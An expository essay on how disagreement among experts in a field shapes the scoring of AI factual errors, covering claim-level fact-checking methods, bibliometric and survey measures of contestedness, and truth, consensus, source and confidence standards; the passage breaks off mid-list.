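# How the contestedness of a field shapes what counts as an AI factual error

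## How AI statements are checked and what makes a field contested

Factuality evaluation measures how often an AI system's statements are correct. Most of these systems are large language models, which write text in response to a request, and a single sentence can contain both a correct date and a wrong name. To score the text, an evaluator compares it with something trustworthy: an answer key, a body of sources such as Wikipedia or the research literature, or the judgement of experts. Developers use the scores to rank models. Seo, Han and colleagues point out in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) that developers also use them to train models, with the fact-checking program supplying the reward.

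All of these standards work best where qualified people agree. In nutrition or theoretical physics, experts may be split, a ten-year-old answer key may record a view that the field has since dropped, and the papers themselves may draw only tentative conclusions. A low score there could mean that the model makes many mistakes, or that the standard had no firm answer to check against. Better training helps with mistakes but can't fix a faulty answer key or settle a question that nobody can answer, so it matters which of these a score reflects. Do contested fields inherently produce more failed checks, and how many of those failures are errors by the AI?

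### From a paragraph to a score

Most current checks follow a pattern that Min, Krishna and colleagues set out in *FActScore* (2023): split the text into small claims, compare each with a source, and count the share that the source supports. Take an invented answer to a question about red wine:

> Red wine comes from dark-skinned grapes and usually contains 12 to 15 per cent alcohol. Moderate drinking protects the heart, which is why some doctors recommend a glass with dinner. Think of it as a bodyguard for your arteries.

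A claim is one checkable statement from an AI's answer. This answer makes at least five, about the grapes, the alcohol content, the benefit to the heart, the doctors' recommendation, and the doctors' reason for making it. Min and colleagues split answers into claims this small because a sentence is often only partly right, and a label such as "partly supported" leaves each checker to decide how much support is enough.

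The bodyguard sentence is harder to classify. FActScore's splitting step extracts everything, including figures of speech. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that this penalises a model for sentences that no source could confirm. Their splitter leaves out advice, fiction and opinion, and keeps only statements that describe a single event or state, along with the details of time, place and relation that identify it. It also uses the neighbouring sentences to replace a pronoun such as "it" with "red wine" before the statement is checked. Some statements cannot be split at all. Song and colleagues give the example of a karate victory that "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. A source can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one solidified the other. The doctors' reason in the wine answer poses the same problem.

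The next step is to gather evidence. Min and colleagues retrieve passages from Wikipedia, while Song and colleagues use the claim as a Google query and keep up to ten results. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) uses the full text of survey papers for one of its measures. A person or a second language model then compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict, such as supported, contradicted or undecided.

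An answer's FActScore is S/A, where A is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that the source supports. A model's score is the average over all the prompts it answers. Suppose the source supports the claims about the grapes, the alcohol and the doctors' recommendation but not the other two. The answer scores 3/5, or 60 per cent. If we count the bodyguard as a sixth claim, the same text scores 50 per cent.

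S/A measures only precision, so a model can keep its score high by making few claims. Song and colleagues add a recall term, which they take from SAFE, an earlier check that also relies on Google. Precision is P = S/A and recall is R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the median number of claims in models' answers to prompts of that kind. The score is 2PR/(P + R). If K is 6, the five-claim version of the wine answer has P = 0.6, R = 0.5 and a score of about 0.55.

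Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind their method: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim counts equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions, and they warn that the method does not suit debatable facts or sources that often conflict. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions.

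Evaluators have since applied the method well beyond biographies. Abu Ahmad and colleagues applied both measures to fields from engineering to the humanities. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) keeps the three steps of splitting, retrieving and verifying, but notes that the original splitter often produces claims that no external source could verify when the questions are open-ended. *EAVer* (2026) replaces the fixed sequence with an AI agent that groups related claims, selects those that need a search and stores evidence for reuse. Its verdicts are still "supported" and "unsupported".

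### Why a check fails

A verification failure is a claim that a check does not mark as supported, whatever the reason. A factual error is a claim that is wrong by a stated standard. A verification failure can have four different causes, so if a check marks 60 per cent of claims as supported, the other 40 per cent are not necessarily factual errors.

The claim may simply be wrong. One AI-written biography that Min and colleagues examined gave November 2023 as the date the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, but the date on Wikipedia is November 2020.

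The answer key may also be wrong. Another biography said that Zamfir Arbore worked on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Annotators rejected the claim because Arbore's Wikipedia page does not mention it, although the page on *Românul* does. Keys can also become outdated. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) built theirs from expert-run databases in biology, physics and astronomy, and they warn that any delay in updating those databases can carry over to the keys.

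Experts may also disagree, so that one qualified checker would pass a claim that another would fail. An answer key with a single answer per claim hides this disagreement. For *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of news reporting, a top tier of experts adjudicates the reference labels. This gives the scorer a usable key, but an expert whose label was overruled isn't necessarily wrong.

Sometimes the checker finds no usable evidence. Song and colleagues describe a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era; the search results never mentioned the two together. Another claim was about an unidentified 2019 systematic review on nicotine. They concede that in such cases it is hard to decide whether the model made the statement up.

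These causes can overlap. A claim for which nobody finds evidence may also be false, and a confident statement on a divided question is an error by some standards and not by others. People have to separate the causes by hand. Seo and colleagues collected cases in which automatic fact-checkers disagreed with the labels of existing benchmarks, and had two annotators read the checker's reasoning in each. When nothing in the case was debatable, sound reasoning meant that the benchmark's label was wrong, and unsound reasoning meant that the checker was wrong. All other cases were classed as ambiguous. The same sorting would work for an AI's own claims, except that it would not isolate disagreement among experts. Seo and colleagues compare each statement with a single document, so their ambiguous cases involve vague wording, missing context and rounding problems.

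How much disagreement a score can reflect depends on the verdicts that the check allows. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of claims from fact-checking organisations, added a verdict for conflicting evidence because sources may "legitimately disagree". That verdict also covers cherry-picking, in which true statements mislead by leaving out context, so it mixes honest disagreement with something closer to deception. Ai and colleagues put the burden of proof on the claim, so "refute" includes cases where a thorough search finds nothing in its favour. The verdict therefore means that the evidence does not warrant accepting the claim, which is weaker than calling it false.

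| Check | Possible verdicts | Verdict when evidence is missing | Verdict when evidence conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | supported, not supported, irrelevant | not supported | none; the method assumes that sources agree |
| Song and colleagues | supported, unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Schlichtkrull and colleagues | supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | not enough evidence | conflicting evidence/cherry-picking |
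| Ai and colleagues | support, refute, uncertain | refute, after a thorough search | uncertain |

Song and colleagues start with a larger set of labels (supported, contradicted and inconclusive), then merge the last two. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly uses four labels, including "unverifiable", but counts only "supported" as support, so an unverifiable claim is treated no better than a non-factual one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instead keeps the four AVeriTeC verdicts and reports the two undecided ones separately.

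### What makes a field contested

Contestedness is how much qualified people in a field disagree, at a given time, about a claim or about the field's claims in general. Consensus is agreement on a claim, at a given time, among most people qualified to judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) counts someone who believes a claim and someone who suspends judgement on it as disagreeing. It also allows a looser sense in which any difference in confidence is a disagreement. Two physicists who lean towards the same theory, one with 55 per cent confidence and the other with 95, disagree in this looser sense, though they might give the theory the same verdict.

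A research question is open when the evidence does not yet show which of several rival answers is correct. Chemistry World's *For the sake of argument* sorts arguable topics into matters of fact, mere opinion, expert opinion and things as yet unknowable, and much current research falls into the last two categories. A claim is indeterminate when the available evidence and expertise cannot establish whether it is right or wrong.

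In other cases, experts have an accepted answer but are changing it. Early in the twentieth century, doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stress and diet. In 1982, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was responsible, but treatment was slow to change. For some years, a claim about ulcers could be correct according to the newest evidence and still contradict the ordinary textbook.

A hedge is wording that limits the certainty or scope of a claim, such as "may" or "in some patients". Even when researchers agree entirely on a hedged finding, a model can drop the hedge and produce an overclaim, a statement that goes beyond its evidence in certainty or scope. Abu Ahmad and colleagues distinguish overclaims from unverifiable claims. An overclaim often resembles a sound finding, and a lenient checker may accept it for that reason.

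Practitioners can agree on all the facts of a case and still differ about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical doctor, Laksha, whose colleagues lean different ways on whether a patient should have surgery or stay on medication, though all agree it is a close call. Laksha can suspend judgement about which option is best but still has to decide, because putting off surgery amounts to not operating. If an AI system recommends surgery and the answer key lists medication, the check marks the recommendation wrong, even though the doctors may all agree on the evidence.

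Disputes about values can look like disputes about fact. *Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two familiar headlines, that wine is good for your heart and that wine raises your risk of cancer. Both could be true. Whether to drink would still depend on how someone weighs one risk against another and on how much they like wine.

Public controversy over a matter that experts regard as settled does not make it contested in the sense used here, which covers only disagreement among qualified people. The tobacco industry, for example, worked to manufacture a controversy about the health effects of smoking. An automatic checker that searches the open web can find such a controversy and may return "conflicting evidence" on a point where experts agree. It is also possible to overlook real disagreement among experts. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy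 Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that commentators on the gap between scientists and the public seldom consider whether the overall percentages conceal disagreement between scientific fields.

Whether a disagreement among experts makes a claim undecided depends partly on its cause. Drawing on the literature and interviews with experts, Deroover and colleagues sort the causes into those that lie with the expert (competence, interests, outlook), those that lie with the information (the type and amount of evidence, which outcomes are relevant) and the uncertainty of doing science in the real world. Their examples come from health and nutrition, but they expect the same categories to apply in other fields in different proportions. Disagreement is a poor reason to call a claim undecided when it comes from one side's financial interests, and a much better one when equally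 competent experts read the same mixed evidence differently. Counting how many experts hold each view doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Three claims under the same check

No qualified person disputes that a freely falling object near the Earth's surface accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared. An AI statement of this value can still fail a check. Seo and colleagues list the value among the facts that a document may use without stating, so checkers can reach different verdicts depending on whether they already know it. Rounding can also cause a mismatch between the statement and the source. But a checker can settle the matter in a minute with a better source, and everyone would call it an error if the model had written 8.9.

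"Moderate drinking protects the heart" is much harder to check. It was common health advice but has since lost much of its support, so the age of the source matters. It also asserts a cause without hedging and sets no limit for "moderate". A search will turn up pages on both sides. Given those pages, the check by Song and colleagues returns "unsupported", the AVeriTeC scheme has the label "conflicting evidence", and a checker with one older review may well return "supported". Whether the model has made a factual error depends on the date and the evaluator's standard. Advice to have a glass with dinner would also raise a question of values.

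The last claim concerns high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance at much higher temperatures than ordinary superconductors do. Their electrons move in pairs, and physicists have argued since the 1980s over what binds the pairs. Suppose a model writes that magnetic fluctuations bind them. Ai and colleagues distinguish checking a claim against one document from checking it against the consensus of the literature, and here the two checks give different results. A paper by a proponent supports the statement, but the literature as a whole does not settle it. The same would be true if the model named a rival mechanism. An ordinary check can, however, support the statement that physicists disagree about the mechanism.

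## Measuring how much a field disagrees

To find out whether contested fields produce more failed checks, an evaluator needs a measure of contestedness that is independent of the checks. Otherwise the evaluator would be treating low scores as evidence that a field is contested, then using that to excuse the low scores. Sociologists of science have worked on independent measures for about half a century. They have used very different data, from reviewers' ratings to sentences containing the word "controversy", and most of their measures describe a whole field better than they describe any single claim within it.

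### The hierarchy of the sciences

In the 1830s the French philosopher Auguste Comte ranked the sciences by the complexity of what they study. He placed astronomy first, followed by physics, chemistry, biology, and finally sociology, which he considered the most complex and least developed. Later scholars used the ranking to predict that physicists would reach consensus more easily than sociologists, because particles are easier to isolate and experiment on than societies.

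The sociologist Stephen Cole spent seven years comparing the natural and social sciences. In *The Hierarchy of the sciences?* (1983), he concluded that the hierarchy was at least partly a myth, as summarized in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli and Glänzel, 2013). Physics has a larger and firmer core of accepted theories and facts, which makes its textbooks more consistent. But at the research frontier, where scientists produce new results, Cole found consensus equally low in every discipline.

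In *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli (2010) describes the core as what researchers must know before they can contribute to a field. Fanelli notes that most frontier results never join the core, because later work contradicts them or researchers forget them. If Cole is right, physics will look much less contested than sociology on an AI benchmark drawn from textbooks, but the two fields may differ little on one drawn from last year's papers.

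Fanelli and Glänzel thought that earlier tests had compared too few disciplines. They measured features that should vary with consensus in 28,893 papers from 12 disciplines, all taken from the first journal issues of 2012. For instance, authors who share a background with their readers should need fewer pages to explain themselves. Papers did become longer from the physical to the social sciences, and they cited more books and older work. Biology fell in between on almost every feature, and molecular biology was closer to physics than ecology was. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016) compared the language of papers in eight disciplines and also found a consistent difference between "hard" and "soft" sciences, though some disciplines were out of the expected order.

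These results support a gradual hierarchy only indirectly, because the length of a paper does not show whether anyone agrees with it. Sociologists may write long papers because their teachers did. Fanelli and Glänzel accept that such habits play a part, but argue that the subject matter shapes the habits.

### Reviewers, rejections and positive results

Peer review comes closer to measuring agreement, because several experts judge the same work. Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon sent 150 grant proposals in chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics, half of them funded and half rejected, to new reviewers. They concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about as much on who happened to review it as on the proposal and the applicant. Fanelli's literature review reports that physicists agree with one another about colleagues and proposals roughly as much as sociologists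 do.

This is some of the best evidence for Cole's claim about the frontier. But reviewers judge whether a proposal is original and feasible and whether the applicant can do the work, so two reviewers could accept all the same facts and still give different ratings. Agreement also depends on the mix of proposals, and reviewers in any field will agree less if none is obviously bad.

Lowell Hargens used journals' rejection rates instead, and argued in 1988 that consensus was lower in fields whose journals rejected more papers. According to *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (Lamers, Boyack and colleagues, 2021), Cole, Simon and Cole replied that other variables explained the differences and that reviewers' assessments would be a better measure. Rejection rates could mislead because a journal with room for ten papers a year has to reject good ones even when its referees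 agree.

Fanelli's 2010 study compared how often papers in different fields report positive results. Fanelli reasoned that researchers in "softer" fields, where theories and methods are looser, have more freedom to find what they expect and so should report more positive results. Fanelli searched 10,837 journals for papers that used the phrase "test the hypothesis" or a variant, sampled 2,434 of those papers and recorded whether each supported the first hypothesis it tested. Overall, 84 per cent did, ranging from 70.2 per cent in space science to 91.5 per cent in psychology and psychiatry. After adjustment for papers that tested several hypotheses, the odds of a positive result were about five times higher in psychology and psychiatry than in space science. With a further adjustment for applied research, the odds were 2.3 times higher in the social sciences than in the physical sciences.

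Some disciplines were exceptions. Physics and chemistry had a higher rate of positive results than the general social sciences, and the rate was high in all applied disciplines. Fanelli also knew which discipline each paper came from when classifying it, although an assistant with only written instructions classified 18 out of 20 papers the same way.

The main difficulty is that a high rate of positive results has several possible causes. Researchers may be biased, journals may refuse negative results, or the hypotheses may be true. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* cites a later paper in which Fanelli found that the rate rose from 70 per cent in 1990 to 86 per cent in 2007. Science as a whole is unlikely to have become that much more contested in 17 years. Positive-result rates are better evidence of how far to trust a field's literature than of how much its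 experts disagree. That trust matters when the literature serves as the answer key.

### Citation networks over time

Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, devised a measure for a single question, such as whether smoking causes cancer, which follows the literature on it over the years and needs no expert to judge the papers. The US Supreme Court later had to consider whether the children of same-sex couples fare differently from other children, and adams and Light (2015) applied the method to that question in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*. They proceeded as follows:

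1. Search a database for papers on the question. Their search returned 21,369 publications, and they analysed 19,430.
2. Link each paper to the papers it cites.
3. Divide the literature into overlapping periods. The length of each period is the median age of a citation at the time.
4. In each period, use an algorithm to find groups of papers that mostly cite one another, and calculate how separate the groups are. This quantity is called modularity.
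5. Scale the result by the logarithm of the number of papers, because modularity depends on the size of the network, and plot it over time.

Modularity is the share of citations that stay within groups, minus the share that would do so if papers cited one another at random. Suppose a literature has two equally large camps. If papers cited at random, half of all citations would stay within a camp. If the camps never cite each other, modularity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If 90 per cent of citations stay within a camp, it is 0.4. If only half do, it is zero, and the camps have in effect merged.

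Shwed and Bearman interpret high modularity as rivalry and a lasting fall to low modularity as consensus. In the same-sex parenting literature, modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply until the mid-1990s and then stayed low. The search had returned some irrelevant papers, such as studies of same-sex twins, so adams and Light repeated the analysis on three smaller networks, of 523 to 2,912 papers, built outwards from the works cited in court briefs and a paediatricians' statement. Consensus seemed to arrive later in the narrower networks, but from the late 1990s the modularity curves were nearly identical.

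A falling curve shows that researchers have converged, but not on what, so adams and Light had to read the most-cited tenth of the papers from selected periods. The early papers had mixed findings. The later ones overwhelmingly found no differences, and the few exceptions reported advantages for the children of same-sex parents. An evaluator writing an answer key would need to read the papers as well as look at the curve.

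*Symmetry Is Beautiful*, a 2012 article by Shwed and Bearman, describes climate research as a spiral, in which each answer quickly raises new questions, and 1950s smoking research as a cycle, which kept returning to old ones. Research on autism and vaccines showed a flat pattern because scientists kept responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. Someone who only counted the papers could mistake this activity for a scientific dispute.

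The article was a reply to Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark, who objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that the method treats every citation as a friendly tie and a lack of citations as disagreement. Researchers often cite a paper to attack it, so two camps in a heated argument could cite each other constantly and look like one community. Shwed and Bearman answered that their critics had misunderstood the role of the groups, and that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would require the expert judgement their method was meant to avoid. That is a fair defence of the method's purpose, but hostile citations can still distort its results.

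Modularity can also change for reasons unrelated to agreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* tracked two HIV/AIDS journals over two decades, using a network of papers linked by shared references. Modularity rose for most of the period but dropped abruptly in the late 1990s, with no sign that HIV researchers had suddenly resolved their disagreements. Both journals began to label articles by discipline around the same time.

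The measure is especially unsuitable for comparing fields. Fanelli and Glänzel found higher modularity in the physical sciences than in the social sciences and took it as a sign of consensus, whereas Shwed and Bearman took high modularity as a sign of disagreement. Both interpretations can be right. Physicists who work on different problems have little reason to cite the same papers, so separate groups across a whole discipline may reflect a division of labour. Separate groups among papers that all address one question are more likely to represent rival views.

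### Disagreement in the text of papers

Lamers and colleagues looked for disagreement in what researchers write about each other's work. They searched the full text of 3,883,563 English-language papers published in Elsevier journals from 2000 to 2015, focusing on the 118 million sentences that cite another work. They counted a sentence as disagreement if its author contradicted the cited work ("contrary to earlier studies, we find no benefit from moderate drinking") or reported a dispute among others ("whether moderate drinking is beneficial remains controversial"). They did not count hedges, which also vary in frequency between fields.

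To find sentences that express scientific disagreement, the team chose 13 signal terms, including "controversy", "contradict" and "no consensus". They searched for each term alone and near words for studies, ideas, methods or results, which made 65 queries. Two team members independently read about 50 random sentences from each query and judged whether each sentence expressed scientific disagreement. They agreed on 85.5 per cent of the labels. Only 23 queries met the team's threshold, which required both readers to accept at least 80 per cent of the sentences. "No consensus" did very well, but "differ" and "challenge" returned too many sentences that didn't express scientific disagreement.

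The surviving queries matched 0.31 per cent of citing sentences, but the rate varied about tenfold between the five broad fields:

| Broad field | Citing sentences that signal disagreement | Approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% | 1 in 160 |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% | 1 in 240 |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% | 1 in 340 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% | 1 in 670 |
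| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% | 1 in 1,700 |

The order stayed the same when Lamers and colleagues lowered the threshold to 70 per cent, which added 13 more queries. As a further check, they confirmed that the rate of disagreement was 2.4 times higher when researchers cited other people's papers than when they cited their own. The overall rate hardly changed between 2000 and 2015, but it fell by 35 per cent in the physical sciences and engineering.

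The percentages are useful only for comparison. A rate of 0.61 per cent does not mean that social scientists dispute 0.61 per cent of claims. The method misses disagreement that authors express without a citation, spread over two sentences, put in technical language or raise only at conferences. It also misses cases where authors ignore a rival's work, as the paper's peer reviewers pointed out.

Lamers and colleagues also used citation links to divide the literature into 817 smaller fields. Their levels of disagreement mostly followed the ranking of the broad fields, but some stood out. Within mathematics and computer science, transport research, which borrows from management and the social sciences, had the most disagreement. Health policy ranked high within biomedicine, as did marine and forest policy within the life and earth sciences. Fields that study the distant past, such as palaeontology,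 also had high rates, perhaps because researchers can't repeat past events as experiments. In the physical sciences, astronomy and superconductivity were above average.

The figures for small fields are the least reliable. Political scientists study debates and conflicts, so the signal terms match descriptions of their subject matter as well as disputes among themselves. One peer reviewer checked the matches from the journal *Electoral Studies* by hand and judged 37 per cent of them to be false. If the same share were false across the social sciences and humanities, which is unlikely, their rate would fall from 0.61 to about 0.38 per cent. That is slightly below the uncorrected biomedical figure but still more than twice the figure for the physical sciences. The gap between the social and physical sciences therefore looks secure, but fields with similar rates could be in the wrong order.

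### Asking the experts

The most direct way to find out whether experts agree with a claim is to ask them, and Peter Vickers and colleagues have shown that this is possible on a large scale. In June 2023 they invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond to a single statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19. Local colleagues sent the invitations, the survey took about ten seconds, and about a third of those invited (6,807 people) answered.

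A survey measures agreement with a particular wording. When Vickers and colleagues asked astrobiologists in 2024 whether at least basic extraterrestrial life is likely to exist, about 87 per cent of the 521 who responded agreed. Nobody has observed such life, so a model that reported this result as "extraterrestrial life exists" would be presenting a widely shared estimate as a discovery, and the 87 per cent figure would not support its claim.

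The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, shows how much agreement can vary between questions in a discipline known for argument. Of the 1,785 philosophers who took part, about 80 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that there is an external world and that we can know about it. Only 52 per cent favoured physicalism about the mind, the view that it is ultimately physical, and 32 per cent favoured non-physicalism.

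Economics shows a wider range still. The University of Chicago's business school regularly asks a panel of about 40 prominent economists in the United States whether they agree with various statements, and how confident they are in each answer. In 2012, 81 per cent disagreed that rent controls in cities such as New York had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing, and 2 per cent agreed. A year later, 34 per cent agreed that a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 32 per cent disagreed.

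A survey's result can depend on who is counted as qualified, since a physicist's opinion about viruses is worth less than a virologist's. People with strong views may be more likely to respond, and a respondent who records an opinion in ten seconds has no time to examine unfamiliar evidence. Still, unlike the previous measures, these surveys produce a percentage for a stated claim on a stated date.

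### Extracting positions with a language model

No survey can cover every claim that an AI system might make. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) instead tried using a language model to work out the balance of opinion from the literature on a disputed question, how electrons pair in high-temperature superconductors.

They began with 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, nearly 18,000 papers. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then scored each paper from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive) on every mechanism, guided by about 25 examples that experts had prepared. Of these papers, 5,446 scored above zero on at least one mechanism. They gave some support to 1.79 mechanisms on average,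 which means many authors had not settled on one.

Physicists would recognise the history that emerged. Early papers mostly attributed superconductivity to vibrations of the crystal lattice, which explain ordinary superconductors. After copper-based superconductors were discovered in the late 1980s, support spread to several rival explanations, especially magnetic fluctuations. The balance of support also differed between families of materials, so a question about what physicists think causes superconductivity has no single answer unless it names a material.

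Cheng and colleagues checked the method on 50 random papers. They reworded the instructions, paraphrased the abstracts, varied the randomness of the model's output and substituted other models. The ranking of the mechanisms barely changed, and switching models made the largest difference. This stability is encouraging, but the check was limited. Fewer than a third of the papers in the full collection had any score above zero, so a random 50 would contain only about 15 that took a position. All the models came from OpenAI, so they could share the same mistakes. Most importantly, the check could miss cases where a model misreads an abstract the same way every time, because the wrong scores would still be stable.

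The choice of weights matters too. In one analysis, Cheng and colleagues multiplied each paper's score by its citation count and by a factor that favours newer research techniques:

O* = Z × O × C × (average of e^(−α(T − t)) over the paper's techniques)

Here O is the original score, C the number of citations, t the year a technique appeared, T the year 2026, and Z a constant that keeps the scores on a common scale. With their value of α = 0.05, a technique loses half its weight about every 14 years. The reweighting increased support for charge-related mechanisms in copper-based materials and reduced support for lattice vibrations in elemental superconductors, such as lead. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reveal emerging reinterpretations. A simpler explanation is that few people still write papers to defend the textbook account, so a formula that gives newer techniques more weight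 makes settled knowledge look contested.

The same problem affects inferring consensus from a count of papers. Researchers publish on open questions, and a small group that publishes often can produce more papers than a larger group that publishes less. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not fully separate findings from authors' interpretations, or determine whether a citation is supportive or critical. The method can identify the competing positions in a literature too large for anyone to read, but it cannot establish what share of physicists hold each one.

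### Variation within fields and between them

The evidence suggests that claims within a field differ enough in how contested they are that you can't predict how contested a claim is from its field alone.

A discipline's average is a poor guide to a single paper. In Fanelli's study, a paper's discipline and the number of hypotheses it tested together accounted for only 5.1 per cent of the variation in whether its result was positive. That figure somewhat exaggerates the point, because a result can only be positive or negative. Even if every paper in a discipline had the same 84 per cent chance of a positive result, individual outcomes would vary a great deal.

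The expert surveys are more informative because they measure agreement directly. The same panel of economists was nearly unanimous about rent control and evenly split on the minimum wage, so agreement within one discipline can vary across most of the possible range. Physicists similarly agree on the acceleration of a falling object but disagree about how electrons pair in copper-based superconductors. In the data from Lamers and colleagues, whether a field deals with social questions or the remote past sometimes matters more to its level of disagreement than whether it belongs to biology or mathematics.

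The surveys are biased, however, because their organisers choose questions that people find interesting and rarely ask economists whether a price rise usually reduces demand. A sample of textbook claims would probably show high agreement and little internal variation in most fields. To settle the matter, researchers would have to draw claims at random from the core and the frontier of several fields and ask specialists to rate each one on the same scale. Until someone does that, the most reasonable conclusion is that fields differ on average but individual claims differ more, particularly when a sample mixes textbook knowledge with current research.

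### Choosing a measure

Which measure an evaluator should use depends mainly on whether the question concerns one claim, a line of research or a whole field.

1. For a single claim, ask specialists about its exact wording. Let them answer "uncertain" or "outside my expertise", and record the date and who was invited. If a good survey already exists, check that its wording matches the claim.
2. If there are too many claims for that, survey a random sample and use a language model to sort the rest into probably settled and probably disputed. The sample then shows how often the sorting is wrong.
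3. For a research question with a long literature, plot the citation network over time and read the most-cited papers to learn what the researchers agree on. Be cautious if journals changed their labelling or if the rival camps cite each other heavily.
4. To compare whole fields, start with the rate of disagreement sentences and check a sample by hand in each field. Add a measure with different weaknesses, such as a survey. If the two produce different rankings, report both.
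5. In every case, record whether the claims come from the core or the frontier. Two fields may appear to differ only because one sample came from textbooks and the other from new papers.

Positive-result rates and journal rejection rates are not on this list because too many things other than disagreement affect them.

A field-level score is suitable for studying averages over many claims, such as whether models fail more checks in fields with more disagreement. Evaluators should not use it to decide how to treat a single claim. In the physical sciences and engineering, only about one citing sentence in 670 signals disagreement. An evaluator who relied on that figure would treat a model's statement about electron pairing as if physicists had settled the matter. An evaluator could just as easily excuse a real error, such as the wrong year for an election, because social scientists often disagree.

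## Choosing the standard by which a statement is wrong

Whether a model makes a factual error by asserting a contested claim depends on the standard the evaluator uses. A statement might be wrong because it is false, because it departs from expert consensus, because the cited source does not support it, or because it expresses more confidence than the evidence justifies. These four standards give the same result for a statement about the acceleration of a falling object, but they often give different results for contested claims.

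### Four standards

Under the truth standard, a statement is an error if the world is not as the statement describes it. This is what most people mean by an error. It does not depend on expert agreement, so a doctor who blamed ulcers on a bacterium in 1970 would have been right however many colleagues disagreed. The standard is hard to apply in practice because evaluators cannot compare a claim with the world directly, and on an open question they have only the evidence that experts are already arguing about. Evaluators therefore cannot yet use it to judge the most contested claims, although they could keep a model's answers and score them years later.

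Under the consensus standard, a statement is an error if it contradicts what most qualified people believe. Experts usually know more than the evaluator, and a survey can establish their opinion on a given date. The main objection is that this standard penalises people who are right before their colleagues are. The standard also needs a threshold for how much agreement is enough, and there is no natural one. In the benchmark by Ai and colleagues, claims from one biology database needed backing from at least two publications to count as supported, while claims from another needed at least five papers that agreed.

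Under the source standard, a statement is wrong only if the cited document does not support it. Readers can often check this without knowing what the rest of the field thinks. But a source may be mistaken or unrepresentative, so two contradictory statements can both pass if each cites a paper that supports it. Ai and colleagues tested how well a single source represents a consensus. They gave a language model one expert-selected abstract for each of 406 claims in molecular biology, and its verdicts matched the consensus labels only 60.3 per cent of the time. With five abstracts from a search instead, the figure fell to 52.2 per cent. The model caused some of the mismatches by judging too many claims refuted when it found no explicit support. Still, one abstract rarely contains enough to show what a field believes.

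Under the confidence standard, a statement is an error if it goes further than the evidence allows, even if it later turns out to be true. The standard works on open questions, where a model can still be correct by describing the uncertainty accurately. But someone must decide how much confidence the evidence justifies, and experts who disagree about a claim will often disagree about that too. A model could also avoid errors by adding "may" to everything, unless the evaluator penalises too little confidence as well as too much.

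### One minority view, stated in two ways

Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of visible matter can explain. Most astrophysicists attribute this to dark matter, which has mass but gives off no light. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed instead that the laws of motion differ at very low accelerations, an idea called modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND. Its predictions are accurate for the rotation of many individual galaxies but less accurate for clusters of galaxies, and only a minority of astrophysicists favour it.

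A model could state this view flatly: "Outer stars orbit fast because the laws of motion change at low accelerations, not because of dark matter." Or it could attribute it: "A minority of astrophysicists think the laws of motion change at low accelerations, but most explain the fast orbits with dark matter."

| Standard | Stated flatly | Stated as a minority view |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Undecided; an error if MOND is false | Correct, whatever the laws of motion are |
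| Consensus | Error | Correct |
| Source | Depends on the paper cited | Depends on the paper cited |
| Confidence | Error, even if MOND is later confirmed | Correct |

The source standard can reverse the other standards' verdicts, so that a model fails for a fair description of the debate and passes for an unfair one. The title of Milgrom's original paper calls the idea a "possible alternative", so the paper does not support the flat statement, though a later paper by a more confident proponent might. Neither paper would necessarily support the attributed statement, which is about how many astrophysicists hold the view. Supporting that statement requires a survey or a review article.

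The choice of standard can change a model's error rate considerably. Suppose a model makes 100 claims about galaxies, of which 90 are uncontroversial and correct and ten state MOND as fact. Its error rate is 10 per cent by the consensus and confidence standards. By the truth standard, nobody can yet confirm any errors. By the source standard, if the other 90 claims are cited perfectly, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent, depending on the citations for the ten MOND claims.

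### When consensus is evidence of truth

The consensus standard is most attractive as a substitute for the truth standard, but researchers can agree for reasons unrelated to truth, such as a shared bias or a common opponent. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argued that we should trust a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Miller gave three conditions under which this is likely:

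1. The researchers mean the same things by their terms and share basic assumptions and standards of evidence. Otherwise they may agree only in words.
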